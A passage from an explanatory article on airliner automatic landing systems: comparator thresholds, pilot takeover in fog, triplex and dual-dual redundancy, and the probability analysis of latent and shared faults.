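| 4.5σ | 0.14 | 25% |
| 5σ | 0.01 | 63% |

Whether an undetected 3σ fault matters depends on the size of σ. If σ is 0.2° of flight path angle, the fault steepens the descent by 0.6°. Uncorrected from 100 ft, this brings the aircraft down about 320 ft early, where it should still have been about 17 ft up. An aircraft aiming 1,000 ft past the runway threshold would still land safely. If σ is 1°, a 3σ fault brings the aircraft down about 960 ft early, only about 40 ft past the runway threshold and well short of the 200 ft needed for a safe touchdown. In that case no comparison threshold is satisfactory, and the designer has to make the channels agree more closely.

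Requiring a difference to last for a set time helps a good deal. If the comparator disconnects only after two successive comparisons beyond 3σ, nuisance disconnects fall to about 0.14 per 1,000 approaches, the same as for a single comparison at 4.5σ, but the chance of missing the 3σ fault is under 2% instead of 25%. Disconnection takes at least 0.43 seconds longer. The calculation assumes that successive differences are independent, but a gust that lasts a second or two would affect both, so a real system would gain less.

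All these rates depend on the far tail of the distribution, where small errors have large effects. If the real spread is 10% larger than the designer thought, a 4σ threshold produces about 5.5 nuisance disconnects per 1,000 approaches, more than four times the planned 1.3. Howard expected the VC10's thresholds to drift by about 3%, and even that could raise the rate to about 2.1. The differences between the channels may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, because turbulence and bends in the radio beam aren't normally distributed. Elliott therefore plotted the outputs of the two sides against each other, on a ground rig and in a VC10 test aircraft, and counted how often they came close to the threshold. EASA still advises that applicants may have to measure these variables in flight.

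Elliott also reduced some of the differences at their source. In turbulence, gyroscopes measuring the aircraft's rate of roll or pitch could make the two sides diverge enough to disconnect. The company fed the signal from one gyroscope to both sides, which removed the difference, but comparing the sides could then no longer expose a fault in that gyroscope. Elliott accepted this because the gyroscope's filtered signal couldn't produce a dangerous command, and its failure only made the ride less comfortable.

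For the VC10, which could change over to a second autopilot, Howard considered one nuisance disconnect every 50 hours acceptable for safety, though not for the crew's confidence. The specified limit was one per 1,000 hours in each monitored section. If disconnects were spread evenly over time, that rate would produce about 2.4 in the last 100 ft per million approaches. But they are likely to cluster in turbulence near the ground, which may partly explain why the aircraft never achieved an acceptable rate for Category III.

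### What the pilot can do in four seconds

From 50 ft, an aircraft descending at 11.7 ft a second reaches the runway in 4.3 seconds, or slightly longer with a flare. In simulated approaches with cloud bases below 380 ft, pilots spent an average of 2 to 4.6 seconds assessing what they could see before deciding whether to land, during which the aircraft would descend 23 to 54 ft. A pilot who began the assessment only when the autopilot disconnected at 50 ft could run out of height before finishing it. Decision height requires the pilot to make the assessment beforehand, so after a disconnection the pilot only has to decide what to do with the controls.

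In other simulated low-visibility approaches, pilots took manual control quickly and smoothly, with and without a head-up display (which projects flight information onto a screen in front of the windscreen). These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of how pilots would handle an unexpected takeover forced by a fault.

Pilots often find it harder to recognise a fault than to fly the aircraft afterwards. Eighteen airline pilots flew about 700 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with three levels of fault warning. They detected failed displays and passive autopilot failures best when they had the full set of warning lights. In a passive failure, the autopilot stops correcting the path, so there is no jolt to alert the crew. The result supports making the comparator responsible for detecting faults, even when a trained crew is watching.

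The FAA tested takeovers more directly for over five years in the 1980s. *A Final Report of the FAA Low Visibility Simulation* (Oliver, 1989) describes trials in a Boeing 727 simulator that measured how well type-rated pilots from several parts of the industry could detect and correct path errors caused by autoland faults in Category III weather. The trials varied the fog's structure, the visibility, the wind and the mechanical fault. The fog's structure matters because its density can change with height, so a pilot who sees the lights at 50 ft may lose them again lower down.

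These experiments stem from an older question about whether people are better at controlling a machine or monitoring one. In *Automatic Landing*, Majendie (1963) examined people and machines in both roles. He worked for Smiths, which was developing the Trident's landing system, and he concluded that pilot and machine were not really in conflict. Automatic landing, he said, would not change the size of the crew or the pilot's basic responsibilities, and it could improve safety.

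A pilot's work may change considerably even if their responsibilities stay the same. In *Preliminary Report on Airline Pilot Scan Patterns During Simulated ILS Approaches*, Spady tracked the eyes of seven airline pilots in a 737 simulator in Category II weather. They generally scanned their instruments differently with the autopilot flying than when flying by hand, and turbulence made little difference in either case. So a pilot who has to take over suddenly may also have to change how they scan the instruments.

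The evidence is mixed on whether monitoring makes pilots slower to notice faults. In simulators of large jets, pilots who were only monitoring noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than pilots who were also flying, possibly because hand-flying kept the second group busy. In automated driving, people coped better with a disturbance if they had been steering. An autopilot can also conceal a fault elsewhere in the aircraft by correcting for its effects. The pilot may then discover the fault only when the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft suddenly becomes harder to control.

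### A second opinion for the crew

In the 1970s NASA considered giving pilots an independent landing monitor, a device that would use its own information about the aircraft's position to show whether the landing was going well. Karmarkar and Sorensen (1976), in *Information and Display Requirements for Independent Landing Monitors*, hoped that better information for the pilot would let manufacturers build less redundancy into the autopilot, making it cheaper to buy and maintain. They estimated how long the crew would need to detect a fault and to correct the path by hand, and used both times to work out the right response at each height.

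Earlier attempts had gone badly. Bendix tested its Microvision system on a military transport in 1961. The system needed transponders on every runway, and its gyroscopes couldn't keep the image steady, so pilots saw the runway image drift over the real runway. Lockheed's version used radar and was separate from the autopilot, which simplified the failure analysis, but the company didn't finish it, partly because nobody had settled what it was for. McDonnell Douglas's version used signals from the autopilot to predict where the aircraft would touch down. Airlines showed little interest, mainly because this connection made it hard to prove that a fault in the monitor couldn't affect the autopilot.

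A monitor that shares the autopilot's signals may share its faults or introduce new ones, while an independent monitor needs expensive sensors. Neither approach settles what a pilot should do when the monitor and the autopilot disagree at 80 ft. As in a duplex system, there is no third source to show which of the two is wrong. EASA now addresses one version of this problem, for aircraft with a head-up display as a backup to automatic landing, by requiring that display failures not lead the pilot to disconnect a healthy autopilot and follow the faulty display.

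### The dispute over Category III

For years, most regulators avoided relying on a manual landing in Category III. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971) required redundant landing capability all the way to touchdown. The backup didn't have to be another autopilot. A fail-passive autopilot qualified if the pilot also had a protected flight director with its own guidance for the flare, but the applicant had to show that a pilot of average skill could use it to land as consistently as the standard for automatic systems required. After a fault, then, the landing could still continue without a view of the runway. (The Caravelle's early French approval with a single-channel autopilot, if the forum account is right, was an exception to the general view.)

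*Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* (Brown and Gurney, 1979) makes the case for relaxing the internationally accepted requirement for fail-operational equipment below a visual range of 400 m. Regulators had written the requirement nearly a decade earlier. Since then, researchers had learned more about fog, manufacturers had improved avionics and runway lighting, and airlines had gained experience of landing in bad weather. If a simpler fail-passive autopilot was safe enough, more aircraft could land in fog, and airlines would have fewer disruptions and more revenue. The Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, where Brown and Gurney worked, had been testing the idea in simulators and in flight, with equipment that included an airborne "fogblind" to restrict the pilot's view.

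The FAA had already accepted the argument by the time this article appeared. Its *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1977) called the earlier criteria too stringent in some respects and allowed fail-passive landings with a decision height of 50 ft. By that height the pilot had to see enough to verify that the aircraft was in a position to land in the touchdown zone, and had to go around if the view later became inadequate. If the autopilot failed, before or after decision height, the pilot had to go around unless he or she could see well enough to complete the landing safely by hand.

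This rule resolves much of the older objection, because a pilot can climb away without seeing the runway. The remaining risk is that the wheels touch down before the aircraft climbs. The FAA required captains to demonstrate a go-around from a very low height at least once a year, normally in a simulator.

The FAA initially limited the permission to aircraft no larger than a Boeing 727, 737 or DC-9. Decision height is the height of the wheels, and the pilot of a large aircraft sits much higher. If the visibility is 700 ft and the nose hides everything more than 15° below the horizon, a pilot whose eyes are 15 ft above the wheels can see about 455 ft of ground at decision height. A pilot whose eyes are 40 ft above the wheels can see about 360 ft. A later edition of the FAA circular extended the criteria to fail-passive operations by wide-body aircraft.

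Other editions kept the 50 ft decision height but changed how applicants could justify fail-passive landings. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima* limited them to aircraft that had passed "proof of concept" testing with realistic weather, crews and responses to failures. It also accepted landings flown by hand using a monitored head-up display. When the FAA deleted the Category IIIa, IIIb and IIIc definitions from its regulations in 2012, two commenters feared that crews trained for fail-passive landings would start using the lower limits meant for fail-operational aircraft. The FAA replied in *Removal of Category IIIa, IIIb, and IIIc Definitions* (2012) that each operator's authorisation sets those limits and that they would not change.

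The 1977 circular also let fail-operational aircraft use the fail-passive rules. If part of the landing system failed in flight, or was already out of action at departure, the crew could still make a Category IIIa approach with a 50 ft decision height.

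## Three channels or two checked pairs: systems that finish the landing

When two channels disagree, a fail-passive autopilot has to disconnect both, because nothing shows which one is wrong. To finish the landing, a system has to identify the faulty equipment, disconnect it and keep flying on the rest. Designers have mostly done this in one of two ways. A triplex system adds a third channel, so that the two that agree can outvote the faulty one. A dual-dual system has two pairs of channels, and a pair whose members disagree shuts itself off while the other pair continues.

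### How three channels deal with a fault

In the earlier example, one channel called for 2° of up elevator and the other for 5°. If a third channel calls for 2.1°, the fault is almost certainly in the 5° channel. This reasoning holds only if faults are independent, because two channels with the same defect would outvote the healthy one.

*Autopilot flight director system*, a Boeing patent by Cooper, Elliott and Hartzell, describes how a system with three computers shuts off a faulty one. Each computer works out its own command and compares it with the other two. If one computer's command drifts from the others by more than the tolerance, its own check should shut it off. If the fault has also disabled that check, the other two computers can shut it off, but only if both identify it as faulty, since a single computer's comparison might itself have failed.

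After its first fault, a triplex system works as a fail-passive duplex system. The landing continues on the two remaining computers, which keep comparing their commands, and if either detects a discrepancy, the whole system shuts down. With only two computers left, a majority vote can't identify the faulty one, and if both had to agree before a shutdown, the faulty one could prevent it.

The computers also exchange sensor readings, which lets the system survive some combinations of two faults. Suppose the first channel loses a gyroscope and the second later loses its radio altimeter. If each channel relied only on its own sensors, neither could be used. With shared readings, the system still has two good gyroscopes and two good altimeters. In the patent's design, a second sensor failure shuts the system down only if both failed sensors are of the same kind.

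### Taking the middle signal

A monitor takes time to confirm a fault, and the elevator needs a command in the meantime. Averaging the three signals would let a wild one through at a third of its strength. Mid-value selection passes on the middle signal instead. In this invented example, channels A and B are healthy and channel C fails in various ways:

| State of channel C | A | B | C | Average | Middle value |
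|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0° | 2.3° | 2.1° | 2.1° | 2.1° |
| Hardover, nose up | 2.0° | 2.3° | 15.0° | 6.4° | 2.3° |
| Dead | 2.0° | 2.3° | 0.0° | 1.4° | 2.0° |
| Hardover, nose down | 2.0° | 2.3° | −15.0° | −3.6° | 2.0° |

However badly C fails, the middle value stays between the two healthy signals. Here the command changes by at most 0.2°, which would barely affect the aircraft. The selector applies the same rule whether or not anything has failed, so it doesn't have to detect the fault. Once C is out of the system, there is no middle signal, and Cooper and colleagues average the remaining two.

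The protection covers one fault at a time. If C is stuck at 15° and B then fails in the same direction, the middle value is 15°. If B fails in the opposite direction, the middle value is still A's 2.0°, but only by luck. The system therefore still has to find and remove a failed channel, though it can take longer to do so. *Redundant Actuator Development Study* (Ryder, 1973), Boeing's review of aircraft control systems for NASA, states that the delay need only be short compared with the time in which a second failure becomes likely.

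### Voting by force: the Boeing 747

The 747's optional automatic landing system selected the middle value mechanically. As Ryder describes it, each of three autopilots moved the piston of its own small actuator, and all three pistons pushed on a common linkage that controlled the elevators' power units. Each piston was connected to the linkage through a detent, a sprung joint that stays rigid up to a set force, then gives way while still transmitting roughly that force.

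Suppose each detent gives way at 100 lb (an invented figure). If the three autopilots call for different elevator positions, the highest and lowest pistons push the linkage in opposite directions with 100 lb each, and these forces cancel. The middle piston's detent stays rigid, so the linkage follows that piston. The middle piston also has to overcome the spring that centres the pilot's control column, so the spring must resist with less than 100 lb. A hardover drives one piston to the end of its travel, but that piston still pushes with little more than 100 lb, and the other two channels keep control.

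The aircraft therefore stays on its path even if nothing disconnects the failed channel. The 747's monitor compared each piston's position with that of the linkage and declared a fault only if the difference exceeded 7.5° for a full second. With force voting, the aircraft loses very little height during such a delay, so the designer can set a wide threshold and a long delay to reduce nuisance disconnects.

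Small errors could also drive a channel to its limit when nothing had failed. An autopilot contains integrators, which add up a persistent error over time so that the command grows until the error disappears. In a triplex system, only the middle command takes effect. If another channel's glideslope receiver reads slightly high, that channel detects an error it can't remove, and its command grows until it reaches the limit. The 747 fed the difference between each piston and the linkage back to that channel's integrator to keep the three channels together. But Ryder found that similar feedback in Boeing's planned supersonic transport could hide a slow drift, because the system would correct the drifting channel instead of reporting it.

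### The VC10's standby and the Trident's third channel

The VC10 was meant to survive a fault without voting. One monitored autopilot flew the aircraft while a second followed along, and a relay switched control to the second if the first disconnected. Since half of all faults would occur in the autopilot that wasn't flying, only half would require a changeover.

In practice, the second autopilot was often slightly out of step with the first. Lumsden reports that the resulting lurch at changeover very often made the second autopilot disconnect too, leaving the crew with no automatic control. Ryder pointed out that active/standby systems in general are safe only if the monitor detects a fault and switches over quickly. That requires tight thresholds, which also disconnect healthy equipment.

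The Trident carried three channels in pitch and roll. According to *Trident Autoland*, the aircraft was approved for Category II automatic landing in February 1968, apparently with two channels, and for Category II with three channels that September. Category IIIA approval came more than three and a half years later, so having three channels was clearly not enough by itself to earn it.

The third channel didn't eliminate nuisance disconnects either, which Lumsden says troubled the Trident as well as the VC10. Designers had expected the VC10's arrangement to be lighter and cheaper than the Trident's, but the two differed little because a monitor detailed enough to be trusted needs nearly as much equipment as another channel.

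### Two pairs: the Lockheed L-1011

In a dual-dual system, each pair works like the duplex autopilots of the previous section. If its two channels disagree, the pair shuts itself off without identifying which one is wrong. This disables a healthy channel along with the faulty one, but the loss is acceptable because the other pair is already flying the aircraft. If a second fault occurs in the remaining pair, that pair also shuts itself off and the pilot takes over.

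Lockheed used this arrangement on the L-1011 TriStar, a three-engined wide-body that received FAA approval for Category IIIa landing in April 1972, at the same time as its basic certification. According to Throndsen's *Lockheed L-1011 Avionic Flight Control Redundant Systems*, a fail-operational landing needed four computing channels and two servos (the actuators that carry out the autopilot's commands) in each axis. Two or three channels and one servo were enough for a fail-passive landing in Category II.

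The L-1011 combined two self-checking pairs with voting. *Design and Development of the Fail Operative Automatic Landing System* (Gorham, 1969) announced "new electronic voting techniques" for it before the aircraft flew. Each of the four computing channels sent its command to voters just ahead of the servos, so every servo amplifier received the same command. Monitors in front of the voters replaced a faulty channel's signal with zero or with another channel's computation, so a fault in one computation didn't have to disable a servo. A separate comparison within each pair checked the amplifiers for faults.

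The 747's actuators each followed a different autopilot and resolved any differences by pushing against each other. The L-1011's voters removed most of those differences electronically, before they reached the servos. Two servos still never match exactly, and where they pull against each other, a small command may produce no movement. Lockheed therefore gave one servo enough extra force to always overpower the other.

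Sensors are the expensive part of a dual-dual system. If each pair needs two independent sets, the aircraft needs four, but Lockheed managed with fewer. Pitch and roll each used three accelerometers and three attitude signals. The aircraft had only two glideslope receivers, two localizer receivers and two radio altimeters, but each had two outputs and monitored itself. Throndsen estimated a chance of less than one in a billion that both signals from one glideslope receiver would be wrong at a critical moment without a warning.

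The two compasses, which the system needed to turn the aircraft into line with the runway, had no such self-monitoring, so Lockheed designed the system to stop using them before the last part of the landing. During the approach, the yaw computers compared the compasses and stored the heading error. At 150 ft they stopped using the compasses and tracked any further turning with gyroscopes, so a compass failure below that height had no effect. If a compass failed above the alert height, the crew had to abandon the approach. Throndsen thought this had little bearing on safety but counted it as a failure of availability.

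### Three sets of sensors or four

Cooper and colleagues compared both arrangements with their own proposal, which was meant to need less equipment than either:

| | Triplex | Dual-dual | Boeing's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sets | 3 | Normally at least 4 | 3 |
| Sets of servos | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| After one fault | Landing continues on two channels | Landing continues on one pair | Landing continues on two channels |
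| After a second fault | Disconnects passively | Disconnects passively | Disconnects passively |

By this account, triplex and dual-dual are equally safe, and the choice depends on weight, cost and maintenance. Triplex needs one less set of sensors than dual-dual but one more set of servos. But the inventors had an interest in making the existing designs look heavy, and the L-1011 shows that a dual-dual aircraft doesn't have to carry four of everything.

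Designers can keep self-checking pairs well apart, an advantage that is not in the table, because neither pair needs information from the other to determine whether to shut down. A triplex system needs connections among all three channels to identify a fault, and a fault could spread through any of those connections. Lockheed gave up some of this separation in the L-1011 by sending all four commands to every voter.

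Boeing's proposal saved hardware by replacing one set of servos with a calculation. Two computers drove real servos, and the third calculated where a servo should be. This calculation could break a tie between the other two but provided no force. If one servo went hardover, detents limited its push, and the healthy servo and the centring spring together returned the elevator to neutral. The system was fail-passive until the computers had isolated the fault, and fail-operational only afterwards. That interval would do little harm at 1,000 ft, but at 50 ft the elevator should be raising the nose, and a second at neutral brings the aircraft nearly 12 ft closer to the ground without a flare.

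Digital computers added the risk that redundant channels running identical programs could contain identical mistakes. The patent application *Digital fail operational automatic flight control system utilising redundant dissimilar data processing* describes a dual-dual system in which each of two subsystems has a two-channel computer. One channel has a single processor and the other has two, and the processing differs so that a software error is less likely to affect the whole system at once.

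Airliners in service today use both arrangements. The Boeing 777 has three autopilot computers. The Airbus A320 has two, each with a section that issues commands and another that checks them. The 777 shows LAND 3 when the system is fail-operational, LAND 2 when it is only fail-passive, and NO AUTOLAND when it can't land the aircraft. For the first two states, the A320 shows CAT 3 DUAL and CAT 3 SINGLE. Boeing's numbers are not weather categories, so an aircraft showing LAND 2 may still be able to land in Category III conditions with a decision height.

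The FAA now advises against using categories as status messages in new designs and gives LAND 3 and DUAL as suitable alternatives. A pilot could take "CAT III" on the display as permission to land in Category III conditions, when the aircraft is working properly but the runway, the crew or the airline lacks approval. Regulators may also redefine the categories, as ICAO did when it dropped the subdivisions of Category III.

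### Above and below the alert height

Suppose an aircraft with an alert height of 200 ft loses one of its three channels at 600 ft. A caution sounds or lights up, the status drops to fail-passive, and the crew goes around unless they can continue under the fail-passive rules. At 600 ft they have about 50 seconds before touchdown, and a go-around is a routine manoeuvre.

If the same channel fails at 150 ft, the landing continues and the crew is not alerted. The FAA requires this alert to be suppressed from the alert height down to taxi speed, but loss of the whole system still sets off a warning at any height.

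The argument for withholding the alert is that, under the alert-height rule, the crew should continue the landing anyway. An alert would distract them without calling for any action, and it might prompt a needless go-around close to the ground. The risk of continuing is small by comparison. If each remaining channel fails once in 5,000 hours, as in the earlier example, the chance that either will fail in the last 17 seconds is about two in a million, and even then the pair should disconnect cleanly and warn the pilots.

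The main objection to suppressing the warning is that a pilot who knew the system had no spare channel left could prepare to take over. Suppression is easy to justify before touchdown, when there is hardly time for this to help, but harder to justify during the rollout. An aircraft that slows from 120 knots to 30 at 5 ft per second per second takes about half a minute, longer than the whole descent from 200 ft, and the pilot could spend that time with their feet ready on the rudder pedals and brakes. The usual answer would be that pilots should be ready on every automatic landing, since a system can also fail completely without losing a channel first, but people are seldom as alert after hundreds of uneventful landings as they would be after a specific warning.

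The boundary is also less sharp than the rule implies. If the monitor takes a second to confirm a fault, a channel failure at 205 ft isn't confirmed until the aircraft is at about 193 ft, so the crew gets no alert. This does little harm, because the danger of continuing is almost the same at both heights.

The failure can't stay hidden after the landing, or the next flight would begin without a spare channel. The FAA says crews and operators should be able to check the system's capability before departure and in flight. Cooper and colleagues included a maintenance panel that stores detected faults and retains them if power is lost.

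### A fail-passive autopilot with a head-up display

An airline can also have a fail-operational system without a second full autopilot. A hybrid system combines a fail-passive autopilot with a head-up display that has its own landing guidance. The autopilot flies the approach and landing. If it disconnects below the alert height, the pilot takes the controls and follows the display's commands through the flare, whether or not the runway is visible. The hybrid resembles the protected flight director that the FAA accepted as a backup in 1971, except that the guidance now appears in the pilot's forward view.

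This pilot needs to react quickly but, unlike a pilot taking over from an ordinary fail-passive autopilot, doesn't need to judge the aircraft's position from a few lights in the fog. Suppose the autopilot disconnects at 50 ft, just before the flare, with the aircraft in trim and sinking at 11.7 ft a second. A pilot who reacts in one second starts to flare at 38 ft. A pilot who takes three seconds starts at 15 ft and has to flare about two and a half times as hard to touch down at the same gentle rate.

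The FAA warns that two fail-passive systems don't necessarily make a fail-operational one. Each must be reliable and meet the fail-passive requirements independently, so an excellent autopilot can't make up for a poor display. For the display, fail-passive means that a pilot following faulty guidance will notice and stop following it before the aircraft strays significantly. If the autopilot can't steer along the runway after touchdown, the display must also guide the pilot in doing so.

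Applicants must demonstrate the takeover with realistic reaction times, and the aircraft must still touch down within the normal limits. They test it with no outside view, with a normal view, and with a view that conflicts with the instruments, as when the localizer is slightly off the runway's centreline and the display guides the pilot to one side of the lights. Test pilots who fly landings by hand on a head-up display shouldn't have had special practice with its failures, and they shouldn't be told when a failure is coming. Applicants must also show that a pilot can finish the landing after either half of the hybrid fails below the alert height, even if the airline's procedures call for a go-around.

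## Calculating the chance of losing the system

A triplex or dual-dual system can finish the landing after one fault, so the aircraft loses the system only if a second fault follows in the seconds before touchdown. Such a loss is too rare to measure, so designers calculate its chance from the failure rate of a single channel. For example, each channel might fail once in 1,000 hours on average.

### Two faults in seventeen seconds

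The FAA starts the exposure time for a fail-operational system at 200 ft, which at 700 ft a minute is 17.1 seconds, or 0.00476 hours, before touchdown. For a constant failure rate λ, the chance of a failure in time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and over a time this short that is almost exactly λ*t*:

*p* = 1/1,000 × 0.00476 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

So any given channel fails during the window on about one landing in 210,000.

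A triplex system with channels A, B and C shuts down if A and B both fail, or A and C, or B and C. Each of these pairs has a chance of *p* × *p*, and there are three of them:

3*p*² = 3 × (4.8 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹

That is seven in 100 billion. (Adding the pairs counts a failure of all three channels more than once, but the error is only about three parts in a million.)

In a dual-dual system, a pair shuts itself off if either of its channels fails, which has a chance of 2*p*. Both pairs have to go before the aircraft loses the system:

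(2*p*)² = 4*p*² ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹¹

The calculated chance of loss is slightly higher with four channels than with three because each fault in the four-channel design also disables a healthy channel. The difference is much too small to decide between the two designs. Both are more than 1,000 times better than the limit of one in ten million for a loss with a warning, and more than ten times better than the limit of one in a billion for a loss without one.

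Those limits are per flight hour, while the results are per landing. The usual conversion divides by the length of the flight, which would make the same landing system look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight. The FAA's general guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, instead requires the applicant to divide by one hour when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. A landing failure with a chance of one in a billion therefore counts as one in a billion per hour even on a two-hour flight. The analysis should also normally treat Category III weather as certain, so the applicant can't lower the figure on the grounds that fog is rare.

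For a duplex system, the window starts at 100 ft and lasts 8.6 seconds, so each channel's chance of failing is half as large. A failure in either one disconnects the autopilot:

2 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁶

This is one disconnection in about 210,000 approaches, and the limit is one in 1,000, so equipment faults leave nearly all of the allowance for nuisance disconnects. The comparator with a 4σ threshold in the earlier example produced about 270 times as many disconnections as these faults do, although nothing had failed.

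The fail-operational result leaves a suspiciously large margin. By this arithmetic, the triplex system would meet the limit of one in ten million even if each channel failed once every 26 hours, but few engineers would want to fly with equipment that unreliable.

The answer is so small because *p* is squared, and that calculation depends on several assumptions. A fault in one channel must not make a fault in another more likely, the failure rates must be about right, and the monitors must detect every fault as it happens. All the channels must also be working when the aircraft passes 200 ft, because otherwise the exposure time is much longer than 17 seconds.

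### Faults that were already there

The part of each channel that calculates the flare has no effect on the aircraft until about 50 ft. If it failed last week, the fault could have stayed latent, because the channel could still follow the radio beams perfectly on every approach before a pilot landed by hand.

Suppose, harshly, that every channel fault stays hidden until mechanics carry out a check, which they do every 100 hours. On an average landing the last check was 50 hours ago, so the chance that a given channel is already faulty is about 50/1,000, or 0.05. The system is now lost if one channel has a hidden fault and another fails in the last 17 seconds. This can happen in six ways, since any of the three channels can have the hidden fault and either of the other two can then fail:

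6 × 0.05 × 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

The result is 14 times the permitted rate and about 21,000 times the original answer, with exactly the same equipment.

Even that leaves out the landings on which two channels already have hidden faults. The chance of this rises with the square of the time since the last check. Averaged over the interval *T* between checks, it is (λ*T*)², which is 0.1², or one landing in 100. On those landings the aircraft would pass 200 ft with at most one good channel, and two channels that had failed in the same way could outvote the good one.

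The FAA therefore requires applicants to address every latent fault that may exist before the exposure time begins. The system does much of this with a self-test during the approach. The test typically feeds known signals into each channel and checks that the channel responds correctly and that the monitors trip when they should. If everything passes, the cockpit display shows LAND 3 or its equivalent. Trine (2001), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, says this display works only below 1,500 ft.

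If the test takes place at 1,500 ft and finds every fault, no fault can be more than 129 seconds old at touchdown. The chance that a given channel fails in that time is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose that any fault after the test stays hidden. The chance of two is still only:

3 × (3.6 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

That is about 26 times better than the limit. The test shortens the period in which two faults can accumulate from days to about two minutes, though it doesn't make any part more reliable.

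Real tests miss some faults. If this one misses 1%, each channel develops an undetected fault once in 100,000 hours, and these faults accumulate until a fuller check finds them. With a fuller check every 100 hours, the chance that two channels both have an undetected fault is (100/100,000)², or one in a million, which is ten times the limit. Either doing the fuller check every 30 hours or using a test that missed only 0.3% of faults would bring the total just under the limit.

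An airline that lengthens the interval between checks can thus make the landing system miss its safety target without changing the aircraft. EASA wants every check or interval on which the calculation depends to appear in the flight manual or the maintenance manual, including the crew's checks before a flight or landing and the mechanics' inspections.

Monitors are prone to latent faults because a failed monitor has no effect until something else breaks. Suppose a duplex system's comparator fails silently once in 10,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. It is then dead on about one landing in 200. Multiplying that by the 4.8 in a million chance of a channel fault gives a chance of about 2.4 in 100 million that a channel has a fault and nothing disconnects it. Elliott's comparator for the VC10 largely avoided this problem because a comparator failure disconnected the autopilot,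 which revealed the fault.

For latent faults on any system, the FAA's first preference is monitoring that exposes the fault as it happens. Where this isn't practical, the aircraft should test itself, for instance at power-up or before the first flight of the day, or the pilot should start a test. Scheduled maintenance at long intervals is the least desirable option. For a latent fault that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the FAA accepts a chance of no more than one in 1,000 that the fault is present, or a demonstration that it can't stay hidden for more than one flight. A channel that fails once in 1,000 hours would reach the one-in-1,000 limit in a single hour. The FAA allows exceptions where meeting that limit would require complicated work on the flight line, because mechanics could introduce new faults while looking for old ones.

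A worked example in the same guidance shows why the FAA limits latent faults separately from the overall probability. One part fails once in ten million hours, and its failure is obvious. Another fails four times in a million hours and stays hidden until a check every 1,000 hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of having both is:

(2.5 × 10⁻⁷) × (4 × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁹

The design doesn't comply, even though the product of the two probabilities looks acceptable. The hidden fault can be present on one flight in 250, and on each of those flights a single further failure would cause a catastrophe.

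### One fault in a hundred

Now suppose that the pre-landing test is perfect, but that 1% of channel faults strike all the channels at once, perhaps because of a shared power supply or a mistake in identical software. Reliability engineers often call this fraction the beta factor. The chance of losing everything to one of these faults is:

0.01 × *p* = 0.01 × 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸

This is about 700 times the chance of two independent faults, even though 99% of faults are still independent. The two risks would be equal if only one fault in 70,000 were shared. With any larger fraction, the shared faults dominate, and the usual ways of improving a redundant system stop working very well:

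| Triplex system | Loss through independent faults | Loss through a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With a fourth channel, so that three have to fail | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With channels ten times as reliable | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| With 0.1% of faults shared instead of 1% | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Adding a fourth channel cuts the risk from independent failures by a factor of more than 100,000, but it does not reduce the main risk, which comes from faults the channels share. Making every channel ten times as reliable helps no more than removing nine-tenths of the shared faults, and would probably cost much more.

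Five in 100 million is about half the limit for a loss with a warning, so a triplex system with this beta factor meets that limit. But the figure is about 50 times the limit for a loss without a warning. To meet both limits, the designer would have to show that the warning works for about 98 in every 100 shared faults. That could be difficult, because a comparison monitor detects a fault only when the channels disagree, and channels that fail in the same way may still agree.

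The 1% is an assumption, and the FAA gives no figure for it. Under the FAA's guidance, an applicant can't rely only on multiplying by a small fraction. If the applicant can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one failure, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

Analysts therefore have to search for shared causes. They check each zone of the aircraft for boxes and cables close enough to damage each other. They also work out everything that an outside event, such as fire, lightning or a burst tyre, could affect. In a common mode analysis, they check whether the same error in specification, manufacture or maintenance could cause failures that the calculation treats as independent. These studies make it possible to remove shared causes that somebody has thought of, but they don't give a rate for the others. That rate affects the result more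 than any other number in the calculation, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### From three channels to thousands of parts

A channel's failure rate is calculated from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose that in a million hours a channel's gyroscopes fail 200 times, its ILS receiver 150 times, its radio altimeter 100, its computer 300, its servo 150, and its power supply and wiring 100. If the channel needs all of them to work, it fails 1,000 times in a million hours, or once every 1,000 hours.

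Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to work upward from the parts and find out what each failure does. A radio altimeter, for example, can go dead, stick at one height or read too high. Each failure has its own rate and its own effect on the aircraft. A dead altimeter is easy to detect, but one that reads 20 ft too high makes the flare start late. The analysis must also cover the electrical and hydraulic systems that power the autopilot. According to Gorham, Lockheed considered the systems of the whole aircraft when it designed the L-1011's landing system.

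A fault tree works downward from the event the designer wants to avoid, such as total loss of automatic control below 200 ft. The analyst writes the possible causes under that event and joins them with gates. An AND gate means all the inputs have to happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate means any one input is enough, so small probabilities add. The tree for the triplex system has an OR gate at the top with four inputs: A and B fail, A and C fail, B and C fail, or a shared fault disables all three. The analyst then breaks down each channel's failure in the same way until the tree reaches parts with known failure rates.

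The fault tree is most useful when the same part appears in two places. Suppose channels A and B draw power from one supply, which fails once in 100,000 hours. Each channel's failure rate includes the supply, so an analyst who simply multiplies the two rates can miss that the channels share it. But a supply failure alone disables both channels, with a chance of about 4.8 in 100 million during the window, as high as the chance from the 1% of shared faults. Analysts use the tree to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the event at the top. In this example, the supply failure would be a minimal cut set by itself.

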